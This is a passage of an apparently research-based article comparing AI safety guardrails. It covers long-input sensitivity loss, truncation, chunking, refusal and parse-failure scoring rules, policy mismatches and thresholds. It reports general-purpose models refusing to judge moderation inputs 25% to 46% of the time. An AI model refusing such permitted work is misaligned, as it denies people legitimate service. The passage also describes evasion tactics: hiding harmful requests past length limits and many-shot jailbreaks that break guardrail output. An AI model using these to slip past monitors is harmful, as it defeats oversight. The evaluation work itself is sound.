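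| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 84% to 57% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 81% to 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 92% to 98% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96% to 100% |

Across all 15 configurations, sensitivity fell by an average of 50 points from the shortest inputs to the longest, while specificity fell by about 1 point. The paper describes the fall in sensitivity as steady, although a few versions of Nemotron and Llama Guard recovered slightly at the longest lengths.

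WildGuard is almost 3 points ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B at 256 words but 68 points behind at 4,096. A tester who used only short prompts would therefore recommend WildGuard, which would be the worse choice for a company that screens long documents. The rest of the ranking is more stable. Twenty of the 105 pairs of configurations change order between the shortest and longest inputs (Kendall's tau = 0.62), and 14 of those 20 include WildGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard.

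Truncation probably doesn't explain much of the drop in sensitivity on longer inputs. Llama Guard 3's sensitivity fell from 66% to 15%, even though the longest inputs were about 43,000 tokens, a third of its documented limit. At that length, it produced no unreadable outputs but classified more inputs as safe.

The loss of sensitivity could come from the length of the input or from harmless text obscuring the unsafe message. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues also tested inputs that repeated the unsafe message until they reached the target length. Average sensitivity on these fell by 18 points, from 85% to 68%, compared with 51 points when Wikipedia text filled the space. On a simple reading, the harmless text accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. But repetition also makes the harm easier to detect, because a guardrail that misses one copy may still catch another. The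 control may therefore understate the effect of length.

The average sensitivity of six guardrails still fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was chat logs, computer code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia text.

### Diluted attention

A language model weighs all the earlier tokens whenever it writes a new one. These weights, called attention, add up to 1, so a longer input leaves less for each token on average. Chen and colleagues measured attention just before the verdict in six guardrails. The unsafe message received only a third to a fifth as much attention in the longest inputs as in the shortest.

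They then looked at the raw numbers, or logits, that the model assigns to the words "unsafe" and "safe". The difference between the two is the margin, and it determines the score:

margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)).

If dilution lowers an input's margin from 2 to −0.5, its score falls from 0.88 to 0.38. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the verdict then changes from unsafe to safe, even though the model has processed every word of the harmful passage. The margins on unsafe inputs shrank as the inputs got longer in all six guardrails, and in several they fell below zero.

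This evidence mostly shows that attention, margins and sensitivity decline together, which the researchers acknowledge does not prove a cause. They also intervened directly by increasing the attention on the unsafe message in the 5% of attention units that focus on such messages most consistently. Sensitivity rose by up to 6 points, while the same change in randomly chosen units had almost no effect. Dilution therefore seems to be one cause of the misses, though the intervention recovered only a small part of the lost sensitivity.

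It isn't clear why gpt-oss-safeguard holds up so well. It reasons before giving its verdict, which might help it pick out the relevant passage. But NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B also reasons first, and it fell from 77% to 15%.

### When truncation helps

If irrelevant text weakens a guardrail, removing some of it should help, as long as the harmful part stays in. Chen and colleagues tested this on the six guardrails with inputs of about 8,000 words or more. Average sensitivity was 48% with the full text, 70% with only the unsafe message, and 24% with only an equal amount of filler.

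(That last figure is odd, because those inputs contained nothing harmful to detect. It suggests that some of the flags on the full inputs were also false alarms that happened to fall on unsafe documents.)

Truncation therefore helps if it keeps the harmful passage and hurts if it removes it. If *p* is the chance that the passage survives, these figures imply that a shortened input does better than the full text when

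70.2 × *p* + 24.0 × (1 − *p*) > 47.8,

or when *p* is above about 52%. Real truncation would need better odds than that, because it keeps filler along with the passage.

In user prompts of 16,384 words, guardrails caught a harmful message at either end 31 percentage points more often than one in the middle. Software that keeps only the beginning of an input discards the middle, where the guardrail would have missed more anyway, and the end, where it would have caught more. An attacker who knows the length limit can also put the harmful request just after it.

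Truncation can make a guardrail look better or worse than the model inside it. A harmonized test that cuts every input at the same point wouldn't solve this, because models differ in how much they lose from the missing text and how much they gain from the shorter input.

### Two explanations for one null result

Mahato's study shows that truncation can leave a result unexplained. The study ran the IBM toxicity classifier on several AI models' draft answers to biology questions. Each input contained a question and its answer, and 1,042 of the 1,736 inputs were cut off at the 512-token limit.

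The RefusalBench test set has 47 groups of prompts on matched topics, each with a harmless version and a "dual-use" version that could also help someone cause harm. A useful guardrail should intervene more often on the dual-use version. Mahato could evaluate the answers of two models this way, Gemini 3.5 Flash and o4-mini. For both, the difference in intervention rates was zero because the classifier flagged none of the answers in this test set at the chosen thresholds.

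The classifier may have failed because it detects toxic language, and a calm set of laboratory instructions isn't toxic. Or the dangerous details may have come after the 512-token limit. The data can't separate these explanations, because no pair had two answers that both fit within the limit. In 20 of the o4-mini pairs, one answer fit, and the classifier flagged neither answer. This is slight evidence for the first explanation, but a short answer may also contain less to flag.

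The result is enough for a company deciding whether to use this classifier in a biology assistant, because it shows that the classifier doesn't help as configured. To find out why, a researcher could split the same answers into pieces of fewer than 512 tokens and run the classifier on each. If it began to flag the dual-use answers more often than the harmless ones, truncation was at least part of the problem. If it still flagged neither, the mismatch between toxicity and dangerous biology would be the likelier explanation. Null results are also hard to explain in pragmatic medical trials, but a guardrail tester can rerun the experiment far more easily than a doctor can.

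### Weighting results by input length

The earlier example of two guardrails with different input limits showed that the better choice can depend on the share of long inputs. Chunking can change that choice. Suppose two new guardrails, A and B, have these sensitivities:

| | Short unsafe inputs | Long unsafe inputs | Overall, if 20% are long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as deployed | 90% | 30% | 78% |
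| A, with chunking | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| B, as deployed | 84% | 80% | 83.2% |

B leads A by about 5 points in the as-deployed comparison. If chunking raises A's sensitivity on long inputs to 85% and leaves B's unchanged, A leads by about 6 points in the harmonized comparison.

Without chunking, the two break even when about 10.7% of unsafe inputs are long. The break-even share is much lower for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. If all unsafe inputs were either 256 or 4,096 words long, gpt-oss-safeguard would catch more of them overall than WildGuard once about 4% were 4,096 words long.

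Test sets rarely match any company's mix of input lengths. Chen and colleagues list XSTest prompts averaging 8 words and ToxicChat prompts averaging 28, while half of the inputs in their own test are longer than about 3,000 words. Testers can publish results separately for each range of lengths so that customers can apply their own weights.

### The price of chunking

Chunking usually adds false alarms, because the software flags the whole document if the guardrail flags any piece. If the guardrail wrongly flags 2% of safe pieces and its mistakes are independent, a safe document in eight pieces has a

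1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

chance of a false alarm.

Suppose that, as deployed, A and B each wrongly flag 2% of safe inputs. A company has 10,000 messages, of which 1% are unsafe, and a fifth of both the safe and the unsafe messages are long. With chunking, A catches 89 of the 100 unsafe messages and B catches 83, but A raises about 454 false alarms and B raises 198. Many companies would consider about 256 more false alarms a bad trade for six more catches. To bring its false alarm rate on long messages back to 2%, A would have to wrongly flag only about 0.25% of pieces. That requires a higher threshold, which would also reduce its sensitivity.

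Chen and colleagues tried chunking on six guardrails. They chose the chunk size for each guardrail according to the length of the input and whether it was a prompt or a response, with the option of leaving the input whole. These are the F1 scores on a part of their test set that they hadn't used to choose the sizes:

| Guardrail | Whole input | With chunking |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.808 | 0.828 |
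| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 0.803 | 0.852 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.759 | 0.844 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 0.538 | 0.828 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.500 | 0.774 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 0.484 | 0.796 |

PolyGuard drops from first to third and, more importantly, the gap between the best and worst guardrails shrinks from 0.32 to 0.08. Most of the difference on whole inputs came from how the guardrails handle long text. The choice among the six therefore matters much less for a customer who can add chunking than for one who can't.

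The average false positive rate rose from 17% to 29% and depended heavily on the number of pieces. With 512-word pieces, it was 14% for inputs that fitted in one piece and 35% for inputs split into 64. With 64-word pieces, it reached 75% on the longest inputs.

These rates are lower than the independence formula predicts. If every piece had a 14% chance of a false alarm, an input of 64 pieces would almost certainly get one. The rise from 14% to 35% is consistent with a chance of only roughly 0.4% for each additional piece of filler. That figure is probably low partly because the researchers had already discarded filler passages that guardrails flagged. Ordinary contracts and medical records haven't gone through that screening, so chunking might cause more false alarms on them.

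The test also favors chunking because each harmful message is short and complete. Chunking can miss a request whose parts look harmless on their own, and some of the chatbot failures in RealHarm became apparent only over several messages. Chunking also takes more computing time. In this setup, the guardrails processed about three times as many tokens on the longest inputs as they would without chunking.

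### Refusals as missing verdicts

When general-purpose language models act as guardrails, their own safety training sometimes gets in the way. A tester sends a harmful message and asks whether it is harmful, and the model or the service around it declines to answer. Liu and colleagues found that this happened often with the models they used as hosted guardrails:

| Model | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
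| GPT-4 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.9% |

These models are old, and the rates may be very different for current ones, but any test that includes hosted models needs a rule for such cases. In drug-trial terms, refusals and unreadable outputs are both intercurrent events.

An invented example shows how much the rule for scoring refusals matters. A model checks 100 unsafe and 900 safe messages, and refuses to judge 60 of the unsafe ones and 200 of the safe ones. It flags 30 of the remaining 40 unsafe messages and 20 of the remaining 700 safe ones.

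| Rule for refusals | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as flagged | 90% | 76% | 0.44 |
| Count as not flagged | 30% | 98% | 0.40 |
| Count as wrong | 30% | 76% | 0.17 |
| Leave out | 75% | 97% | 0.67 |

Liu and colleagues used the first rule and counted refusals as harmful verdicts, for fairness. This makes some sense, since a model is more likely to refuse a message that looks dangerous, and a developer could program an application to block whatever the model refuses to judge. But a model could get a perfect score on a test set of only unsafe messages by refusing everything, and on ordinary traffic each refusal of a safe message would count as a false alarm. These models refused 25% to 46% of the time, so their published scores depend a lot on the rule as well as on their judgment.

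### Outputs that the parser can't read

Unlike refusals, unreadable outputs usually contain no hint that the input is harmful. They may have the wrong format or end too soon. For example, GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens per message, so the 128-token limit in the robustness test described earlier would usually cut it off before it gave a verdict. The test would then be at fault, because no sensible customer would set such a limit.

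Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable output as wrong. At the longest length this applied to 40% of WildGuard's outputs, and it explains much of WildGuard's fall in specificity from 84% to 57%. If unreadable outputs were equally common for safe and unsafe inputs, other rules would have given these results:

| Rule for unreadable outputs | WildGuard's sensitivity | WildGuard's specificity |
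|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0.1% | 57% |
| Block the message | 40% | 57% |
| Let the message through | 0.1% | 97% |

No customer could get the first pair of figures, because the software would have to know the right answer to choose the wrong one every time. For research, scoring every failure as wrong has the advantage that no guardrail can gain from failing. But it is harsher than any real deployment, and it hides the choice a customer has to make between blocking too much and letting harm through.

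Attackers can sometimes cause the failure. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds a new request. YuFeng-XGuard caught only 11% of these attacks, but in 88% of cases its output was unreadable because the examples had disrupted its format. An application that blocks messages after an unreadable verdict would have stopped about 99% of the attacks, compared with 11% for one that lets them through. For a customer worried about this attack, this one-line choice in the application's code matters more than most differences between guardrails.

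Mahato found an extreme case in which two general-purpose models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, moderated answers drafted by Claude Opus 4.5. Each moderator had to return its verdict as a single structured object. Claude Haiku's output was malformed in 149 of 240 cases and Gemini's in 9. Every readable verdict from both was "allow". But Mahato's scoring rule, fixed in advance, counted a malformed output as a block when the question was legitimate and gave no credit for it when the question was dangerous. Claude Haiku was therefore scored as blocking 62% of the ordinary biology questions in the test portion, and Gemini 4%.

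The rule is defensible because an application can't use a moderator whose output it can't read. But a developer who saw that 62% of the outputs were malformed would probably change the instructions or the parser before launch. The result applies to Claude with this particular interface and doesn't show that Claude is the worse judge of biology answers.

### Counting all submissions or only valid ones

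If a model fails on the hardest cases, scoring only its valid answers means testing it on easier cases than its rivals. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for including failures in its main analysis, although leaving them out can seem fairer because it isolates the quality of the judgments. Its benchmark, WARD, tests AI agents that manage hospital patients, and the models must submit a structured assessment at each of 240 points in the patients' care. Three models produced no valid submissions. Among the rest, the share of valid submissions ranges from 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 35% for Qwen3-14B.

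Ding and colleagues therefore keep all submissions and treat an invalid one as empty. An empty submission misses every item it should have listed but adds no false ones, and any decision it should have contained counts as incorrect. For a guardrail that lists the kinds of harm it finds, an empty answer would count as a missed detection on an unsafe message but not as a false alarm on a safe one. This rule is more lenient than the one in LongGuard. Ding and colleagues don't apply it fully, however, because their main table has crosses instead of the scores the rule would give for the three models with no valid submissions.

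They also report two other analyses. One scores each model on its own valid submissions. The other compares each pair of models only on cases where both submissions were valid, so neither gets easier cases. With many models, however, each pair may share a different set of cases, so model A could beat B, B could beat C and C could beat A.

The guideline for drug trials includes a similar strategy, which restricts the question to patients who would not have had the intercurrent event under either treatment. In most trials nobody can identify those patients, because each one receives only one of the treatments. Guardrail testers can identify the equivalent inputs by running both guardrails on every input and checking where either one fails.

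In WARD, scoring only valid submissions raised the results but changed which model ranked first on just one of nine measures. This is weak evidence that rankings in guardrail tests would hold up as well. All eight models in the analysis had at least 87% valid submissions, so excluding the invalid ones could make little difference. The analysis left out Qwen3-14B, for which excluding them would have mattered most.

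The right rule also depends on the question. When Ding and colleagues study whether a model later loses track of something it had right, they exclude invalid submissions, because a formatting error isn't evidence that the model changed its assessment. Guardrail testers could make a similar distinction. To compare guardrails as deployed, they should keep all the inputs, allow the retries that customers would normally make, and then block or allow the message as the application would. If they want to compare the models' judgment, they should repair the format where possible, use only the inputs that every guardrail judged, and report how many were excluded.

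If customers handle failures in different ways, the tester can report results for both extremes. Mahato did this for the Gemini moderator's verdicts on o4-mini's answers. Only 6.5% of the moderator's outputs were malformed overall, but 23% were malformed for answers to dual-use prompts, where failures mattered most. On valid outputs alone, the system intervened on dual-use prompts 36 points more often than on harmless ones. Counting the malformed outputs as "allow" reduced the difference to 28 points, and counting them as interventions raised it to 51.

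## Guardrails with different policies and thresholds

Even when two guardrails read the whole input and return clear verdicts, they may be applying different rules. A guardrail built to flag threats and self-harm will probably let through a message about an eating disorder, and a test that includes eating disorders will count this as a miss. A guardrail can also miss a message because its threshold is high, although users may be able to lower that threshold. A buyer needs to know about both kinds of miss, but someone comparing the underlying models has good reason to exclude them.

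### A crisis filter and two general guardrails

Verily, a health technology company, built a filter to detect mental health crises in messages to chatbots. The filter is a GPT-type language model with clinical instructions in its prompt. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared it with OpenAI's omni-moderation and with NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B, an open-weight guardrail.

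Their first test set has 1,800 messages that language models wrote to resemble real texts. Half describe a crisis: abuse, neglect, an eating disorder, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse, violence toward others, or a mixture of these. The other half are routine health messages about topics such as appointments and insurance. The second set has 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset and focuses on suicide and self-harm. Half of its messages describe a crisis. Two clinicians reviewed each set and changed about 7% of NVIDIA's original labels.

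| Guardrail | Sensitivity, Verily set | Specificity, Verily set | Sensitivity, NVIDIA set | Specificity, NVIDIA set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

OpenAI's sensitivity more than doubles, from 0.419 on the first set to 0.882 on the second. The results for each kind of crisis in the first set explain much of the change.

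| Kind of crisis | OpenAI's sensitivity | Does OpenAI's service cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Violence toward others | 0.916 | Yes |
| Self-harm | 0.702 | Yes |
| Suicide | 0.675 | Yes |
| Abuse | 0.493 | Partly |
| Substance misuse | 0.350 | Partly |
| Eating disorder | 0.272 | Partly |
| Psychosis | 0.208 | No |
| Neglect | 0.097 | No |

The last column follows Nelson and colleagues' notes on what OpenAI built the service to flag. On suicide and self-harm together, the service caught about 69% of Verily's messages. Leaving out the other kinds of crisis therefore accounts for roughly 27 points of the 46-point rise between the two sets. The remaining 19 points must have another cause, perhaps the wording, since some of Verily's messages use slang or only hint at danger.

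### How many alarms are real

Crises are rare in ordinary traffic, so Nelson and colleagues also calculated the positive predictive value at a prevalence of 2%. For Verily's filter on the first set, the formula for precision gives

0.990 × 0.02 / (0.990 × 0.02 + 0.008 × 0.98) ≈ 0.716.

The same calculation for all three guardrails, applied to 10,000 messages, looks like this:

| Guardrail | Crises flagged (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,800) | Positive predictive value |
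|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 198 | 78 | 0.716 |
| OpenAI | 84 | 10 | 0.895 |
| NVIDIA | 152 | 2,391 | 0.060 |

OpenAI's alarms are the most likely to be correct, but the service misses 116 of the 200 crises. Its lead is also fragile because it raised only one false alarm among 900 routine messages, and two more would have brought it level with Verily's filter. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.717 to 0.989 for OpenAI and 0.576 to 0.822 for Verily.

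NVIDIA's guardrail flagged 220 of the 900 routine messages. It has 23 risk categories, and Nelson and colleagues don't report which ones produced these flags. If most of the flags came from a category unrelated to mental health, a customer could ignore that category and get far fewer false alarms, as with Llama Guard's flags for specialized advice in the counseling study.

The order changes on the NVIDIA set. At the same 2% prevalence, the positive predictive values are 0.151 for OpenAI, 0.140 for NVIDIA and 0.124 for Verily, with overlapping intervals. About seven in eight of the Verily filter's alarms would be false. A crisis is easy to tell from a question about insurance, so the specificity of 0.992 is probably a poor guide to performance in an app whose users talk about their feelings. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people should review the alarms.

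### What the Verily study can support

Eight of the nine researchers work for Verily and hold equity in it, and the company paid for the study. Verily also chose the kinds of crisis, produced the first test set and employed both clinicians who labeled it. The filter's near-perfect results on that test set partly show that Verily's instructions agree with its own labels.

The second set is better evidence because its messages came from another company. However, it favors NVIDIA's guardrail, which was trained on some of these messages. Verily's filter still had the highest sensitivity, 7.5 points above NVIDIA's and 10 above OpenAI's. Its specificity was slightly lower than theirs, but the differences were not statistically significant.

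The study is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's default flag alone if a company runs a health app and wants to catch all eight kinds of crisis. Verily's filter seems worth trying on the company's own messages. The company should expect many more false alarms than the first set suggests. It should also test whole conversations, because the study tested only single messages.

The study can't show that the model inside Verily's filter is better at recognizing crises, because the three guardrails also differ in their policies, instructions and thresholds. A customer could catch more crises by applying a lower threshold to OpenAI's scores, but Nelson and colleagues tested only the service's ready-made flag. To compare the models, they could have given Verily's clinical instructions to several general-purpose language models and compared the results at the same specificity.

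### Mapping categories to a shared list

One way to harmonize policies is to compare guardrails only on the kinds of harm they all cover. In Verily's test, this would leave violence, self-harm and suicide, where OpenAI's sensitivity is between 68% and 92%, compared with 42% overall.

The tester then has to decide how to score flags on messages about other harms. Nelson and colleagues used OpenAI's overall flag for every category, and when they scored suicide, they counted all flags on other messages as false alarms. This gave OpenAI 293 false alarms and a specificity of 0.825. But 292 of the 293 messages described a different crisis, so flagging them was correct. (The published table seems to swap the false positive and false negative columns for the two competitors, so the counts here are the ones that follow from the sensitivities.) Verily's filter avoided most of these false alarms because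 the researchers scored it on the specific category it assigned.

*Llama Guard* calls this method 1-vs-all scoring and contrasts it with 1-vs-benign, which leaves out messages about other harms. With 1-vs-benign, OpenAI's specificity on suicide would be 899/900. Leaving those messages out is fairer to a guardrail with different categories, but it can be too generous, because messages about similar harms are often the hardest to tell apart.

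Some categories in one guardrail have no counterpart in another. For example, Perspective, an older moderation service, has no self-harm category. Even categories with the same name can contain different rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines self-harm content as content that advocates or encourages self-harm or describes methods. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail from the company Sword Health whose self-harm category covers signs that the user is personally at risk. A message in which a user admits to suicidal thoughts but doesn't ask about methods would be unsafe under the second definition and safe under a literal reading of the first. Under the original Llama Guard policy, even an entirely supportive reply to a user who expresses an intent to self-harm is a violation if it doesn't include links to health resources.

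These differences help explain why guardrails tend to do well on their own makers' tests. In Meta's results for *Llama Guard*, that guardrail did best on Meta's test set and OpenAI's service did best on OpenAI's.

### Giving every guardrail the same policy

If all the guardrails accept a written policy, the tester can give each one the same text, though this doesn't always change the results much. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 with its own policy and then with the benchmark's. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama Guard's score rose from 0.913 to 0.928 on one task. On another, it barely changed, from 0.803 to 0.802, so the policy mismatch doesn't explain its errors there.

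But a guardrail can receive a policy without following it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking messages that broke a rule, deleting that rule from the policy and running the guardrail again, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized guardrail, did so in only 36%. It seems to have relied heavily on what it had learned in training about which content is harmful.

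*SafePyramid* (2026) found that guardrails that accept custom policies were competitive only on its simplest level. Their performance collapsed when rules depended on each other or the policy used an unfamiliar framework. Giving every guardrail the same policy therefore partly tests how well each one follows instructions. This is useful for a customer who plans to write a policy, but it doesn't isolate the ability to recognize a particular harm.

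### One model at two settings

Qwen3Guard shows how much a setting can matter when the model stays the same. Its strict mode counts "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. Chen and colleagues ran the 8B version both ways in their test of long inputs. At the shortest length, 256 words, where length matters least, it got these results:

| Mode | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value at 2% prevalence |
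|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 87.9% | 84.8% | 11% |
| Loose | 56.5% | 96.4% | 24% |

Among the 15 configurations in that test, strict mode ranks third on sensitivity and tenth on specificity, while loose mode ranks twelfth on sensitivity and first on specificity. Both modes use the same weights, but someone who saw the two results under different product names might conclude that one company had trained a much better detector.

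Which mode is better depends on the test set. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, loose mode has the higher F1 on ToxicChat (82.8 against 68.9), while strict mode has the higher F1 on Aegis, an NVIDIA test set (91.4 against 76.0). The labels in the two sets presumably reflect different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

The Qwen3Guard report's headline average for English prompts uses the better of strict and loose mode on each of seven benchmarks, which the report discloses in a note. This gives the 8B version an F1 of 90.0, ahead of PolyGuard's 87.0. With one mode used throughout, it averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both below PolyGuard. Choosing a mode for each dataset resembles what a customer would do with a known policy, but the comparison did not do this for the other guardrails.

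### Matching the false alarm rate

Testers can account for different thresholds by comparing the guardrails' sensitivity at a fixed specificity. They adjust the thresholds until every guardrail wrongly flags the same share of safe messages, such as 1%, instead of setting every threshold to 0.5. Then they count how many unsafe messages each guardrail catches.

A shared threshold of 0.5 doesn't achieve this, because the same score means different things in different guardrails. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for 13 guardrails. The gap ranged from about 9 percentage points for the paper's own guardrail to 26 for a small version of Granite Guardian.

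Comparing guardrails at the same false alarm rate can reverse their ranking. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to classify messages as safe or unsafe and tested it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. At the default threshold, the model was more accurate with reasoning, catching 77% of unsafe messages but also flagging 15% of safe ones. When the researchers tightened the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe messages with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

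This happens because reasoning makes the model very confident, even when it is wrong. In one example, the model initially gave a safe message a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised that to 99% after reasoning. A threshold high enough to remove that false alarm would also remove many correct flags. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a guardrail with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold changes almost nothing.

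So a test that matches guardrails at a 1% false alarm rate penalizes those whose scores add little information to the verdict. The penalty is fair if customers need a rate that low. A customer who accepts 15% false alarms would be better served by the reasoning version, even though the test would favor the other one.

Farinhas and colleagues do the reverse and compare false alarms at a fixed sensitivity. This makes sense for a crisis filter if the customer has decided that it must catch at least 90% of crises. Psychologists played patients in long conversations with a chatbot, and three other psychologists labeled 1,134 of the patients' messages. They judged 42 unsafe. These are the results for four of the guardrails, first with their ordinary verdicts and then at the threshold where each catches 90% of the unsafe messages:

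| Guardrail | Unsafe messages caught by default (of 42) | False alarms by default | False alarms at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 37 | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 30 | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 26 | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21 | 1.0% | 6.6% |

By default, Llama Guard misses half of the unsafe messages and MindGuard misses about an eighth, so a company that won't tune either one should prefer MindGuard. But most of Llama Guard's misses come from its threshold. If a customer lowers the threshold so that Llama Guard catches 90% of unsafe messages, it raises about 66 false alarms per 1,000 safe messages, compared with 31 for MindGuard at the same catch rate. MindGuard is still better, but the default verdicts make Llama Guard look much less capable than it is.

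The matched figures are uncertain because each unsafe message accounts for 2.4 percentage points of sensitivity, so a few unusual messages determine the threshold. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the test messages. A customer would have to choose one in advance using other messages, and might get 80% or 95% sensitivity.

Farinhas and colleagues had an interest in the outcome too, since Sword Health built MindGuard and trained it on the company's own definitions of risk. They gave the competitors custom categories, but these weren't equivalent to Sword Health's definitions. Llama Guard's version lists hopelessness and loss of interest as signs of risk, while the labels treat symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts as safe. This mismatch may have added to Llama Guard's false alarms.

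Guardrails with matched thresholds can still differ in policy. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had people grade messages by severity, then labeled the same messages under strict, moderate and loose policies. They chose a new threshold for Qwen3Guard under each policy, but its F1 on prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one. They conclude that moving the threshold isn't enough. A score trained to separate safe from unsafe messages may not rank moderately harmful messages below extremely harmful ones.

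That conclusion is probably right, but the F1 figures make the problem look worse than it is. Half of the messages are unsafe under the strict policy and only a quarter under the loose one. If a guardrail had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity under both policies, its F1 would fall from 0.90 to 0.82 from this difference alone.

### Comparing whole curves

A tester can compare guardrails without choosing a threshold by plotting each one's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, a guardrail catches more unsafe messages but also wrongly flags more safe ones. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 1 for perfect separation of safe and unsafe messages and 0.5 for guessing.

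AUROC also equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two unsafe messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The unsafe message scores higher in five of the six possible unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 would then flag no messages.

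On Farinhas and colleagues' test, MindGuard 8B has an AUROC of 0.982 and Llama Guard 3 8B has 0.970, so the two rank the messages almost equally well. This fits the finding that Llama Guard's threshold causes most of its misses.

The 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard shows a weakness of AUROC. With default settings, it caught 26 unsafe messages and Llama Guard caught 21, with nearly the same rate of false alarms, but its AUROC is only 0.795. For a guardrail that returns only a yes or a no, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here would be (0.62 + 0.99)/2, or about 0.80. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B therefore seem to add almost nothing to its verdicts. Llama Guard is the better choice for a customer who will adjust the threshold. For one who won't, the two are about equally good, since there were too few unsafe messages for the difference between 26 and 21 to mean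 much.

AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Half of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers false positive rates above 50%, where a guardrail would block most of an app's harmless messages. Two guardrails can have the same AUROC even if one catches far more harmful messages at a 1% false positive rate, which is why Chegini and colleagues argue for testing at the rates customers need. Reporting detection rates at a few of these false positive rates alongside the AUROC would help both customers and researchers.

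Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes have different ROC curves. In the MindGuard test, its 8B version has an AUROC of 0.953 in strict mode and 0.913 in loose mode. These values would be identical if the modes were just two thresholds on the same score. A tester comparing Qwen3Guard with other models still has to choose which score to use.

### Measuring severity with a tool for flagging

Guardrails don't always give the kind of answer users need. Clinicians who assess suicide risk want to know how severe it is, because passive thoughts of death and an active plan call for different responses. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested whether moderation services can help with this, though they ran only OpenAI's. A psychiatrist rated 516 posts from an online forum about suicide on four levels: no sign of personal risk, passive thoughts, active planning, and an attempt or immediate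 danger.

OpenAI's service returns scores for self-harm but not these levels, so the researchers divided the scores into four ranges by hand. They used ordinary F1 to measure how well the service separated the two higher levels from the two lower ones. To measure how well it identified each exact level, they used macro F1, which averages the F1 of the four levels with equal weight.

| Method | F1, high against low risk | Macro F1, exact level |
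|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service, better of two versions | 0.860 | 0.395 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with clinical instructions | 0.836 | 0.562 |

OpenAI's service did better than every other method on the first measure but poorly on the second. It rated 69 of the 123 posts about active planning at the highest level. Its success on the first measure is smaller than it looks because 335 of the 516 posts are high-risk, so calling every post high-risk would score about 0.79. On a second set of 405 sentences written by a clinician, many of which don't mention suicide, its F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, below the 0.50 it would have scored by calling everything high-risk.

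The gap between the two methods doesn't measure the difference between the models. The same psychiatrist wrote the rating scale, the labels and Claude's instructions, though he wrote the instructions before rating any posts. The ranges for OpenAI's scores were rough, and better ones might have helped. Krishnan and colleagues also note that they didn't run the language models with a vague prompt, so they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the clinical definitions.

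Krishnan and colleagues say that companies use services like OpenAI's to handle these messages, and that the mismatch has consequences even if the designers never meant the services for this task. The same defense could be made of the systems in the RealHarm test. A chatbot that treats every mention of suicide as an emergency overwhelms crisis services and may discourage people from speaking openly, while one that gives everyone the same mild response can fail someone in immediate danger. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. An operator that relies on a general moderation flag may not meet this requirement, even if OpenAI designed the flag for another purpose.

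The same mismatch affects Verily's test, where OpenAI's service missed 523 crises. At most 90 of these involved violence, self-harm or suicide. A researcher comparing models could reasonably exclude most of the others as outside the service's policy, but a health app that used the service as its only filter would have missed all 523.

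## Whether a guardrail's score predicts the safety of the whole system

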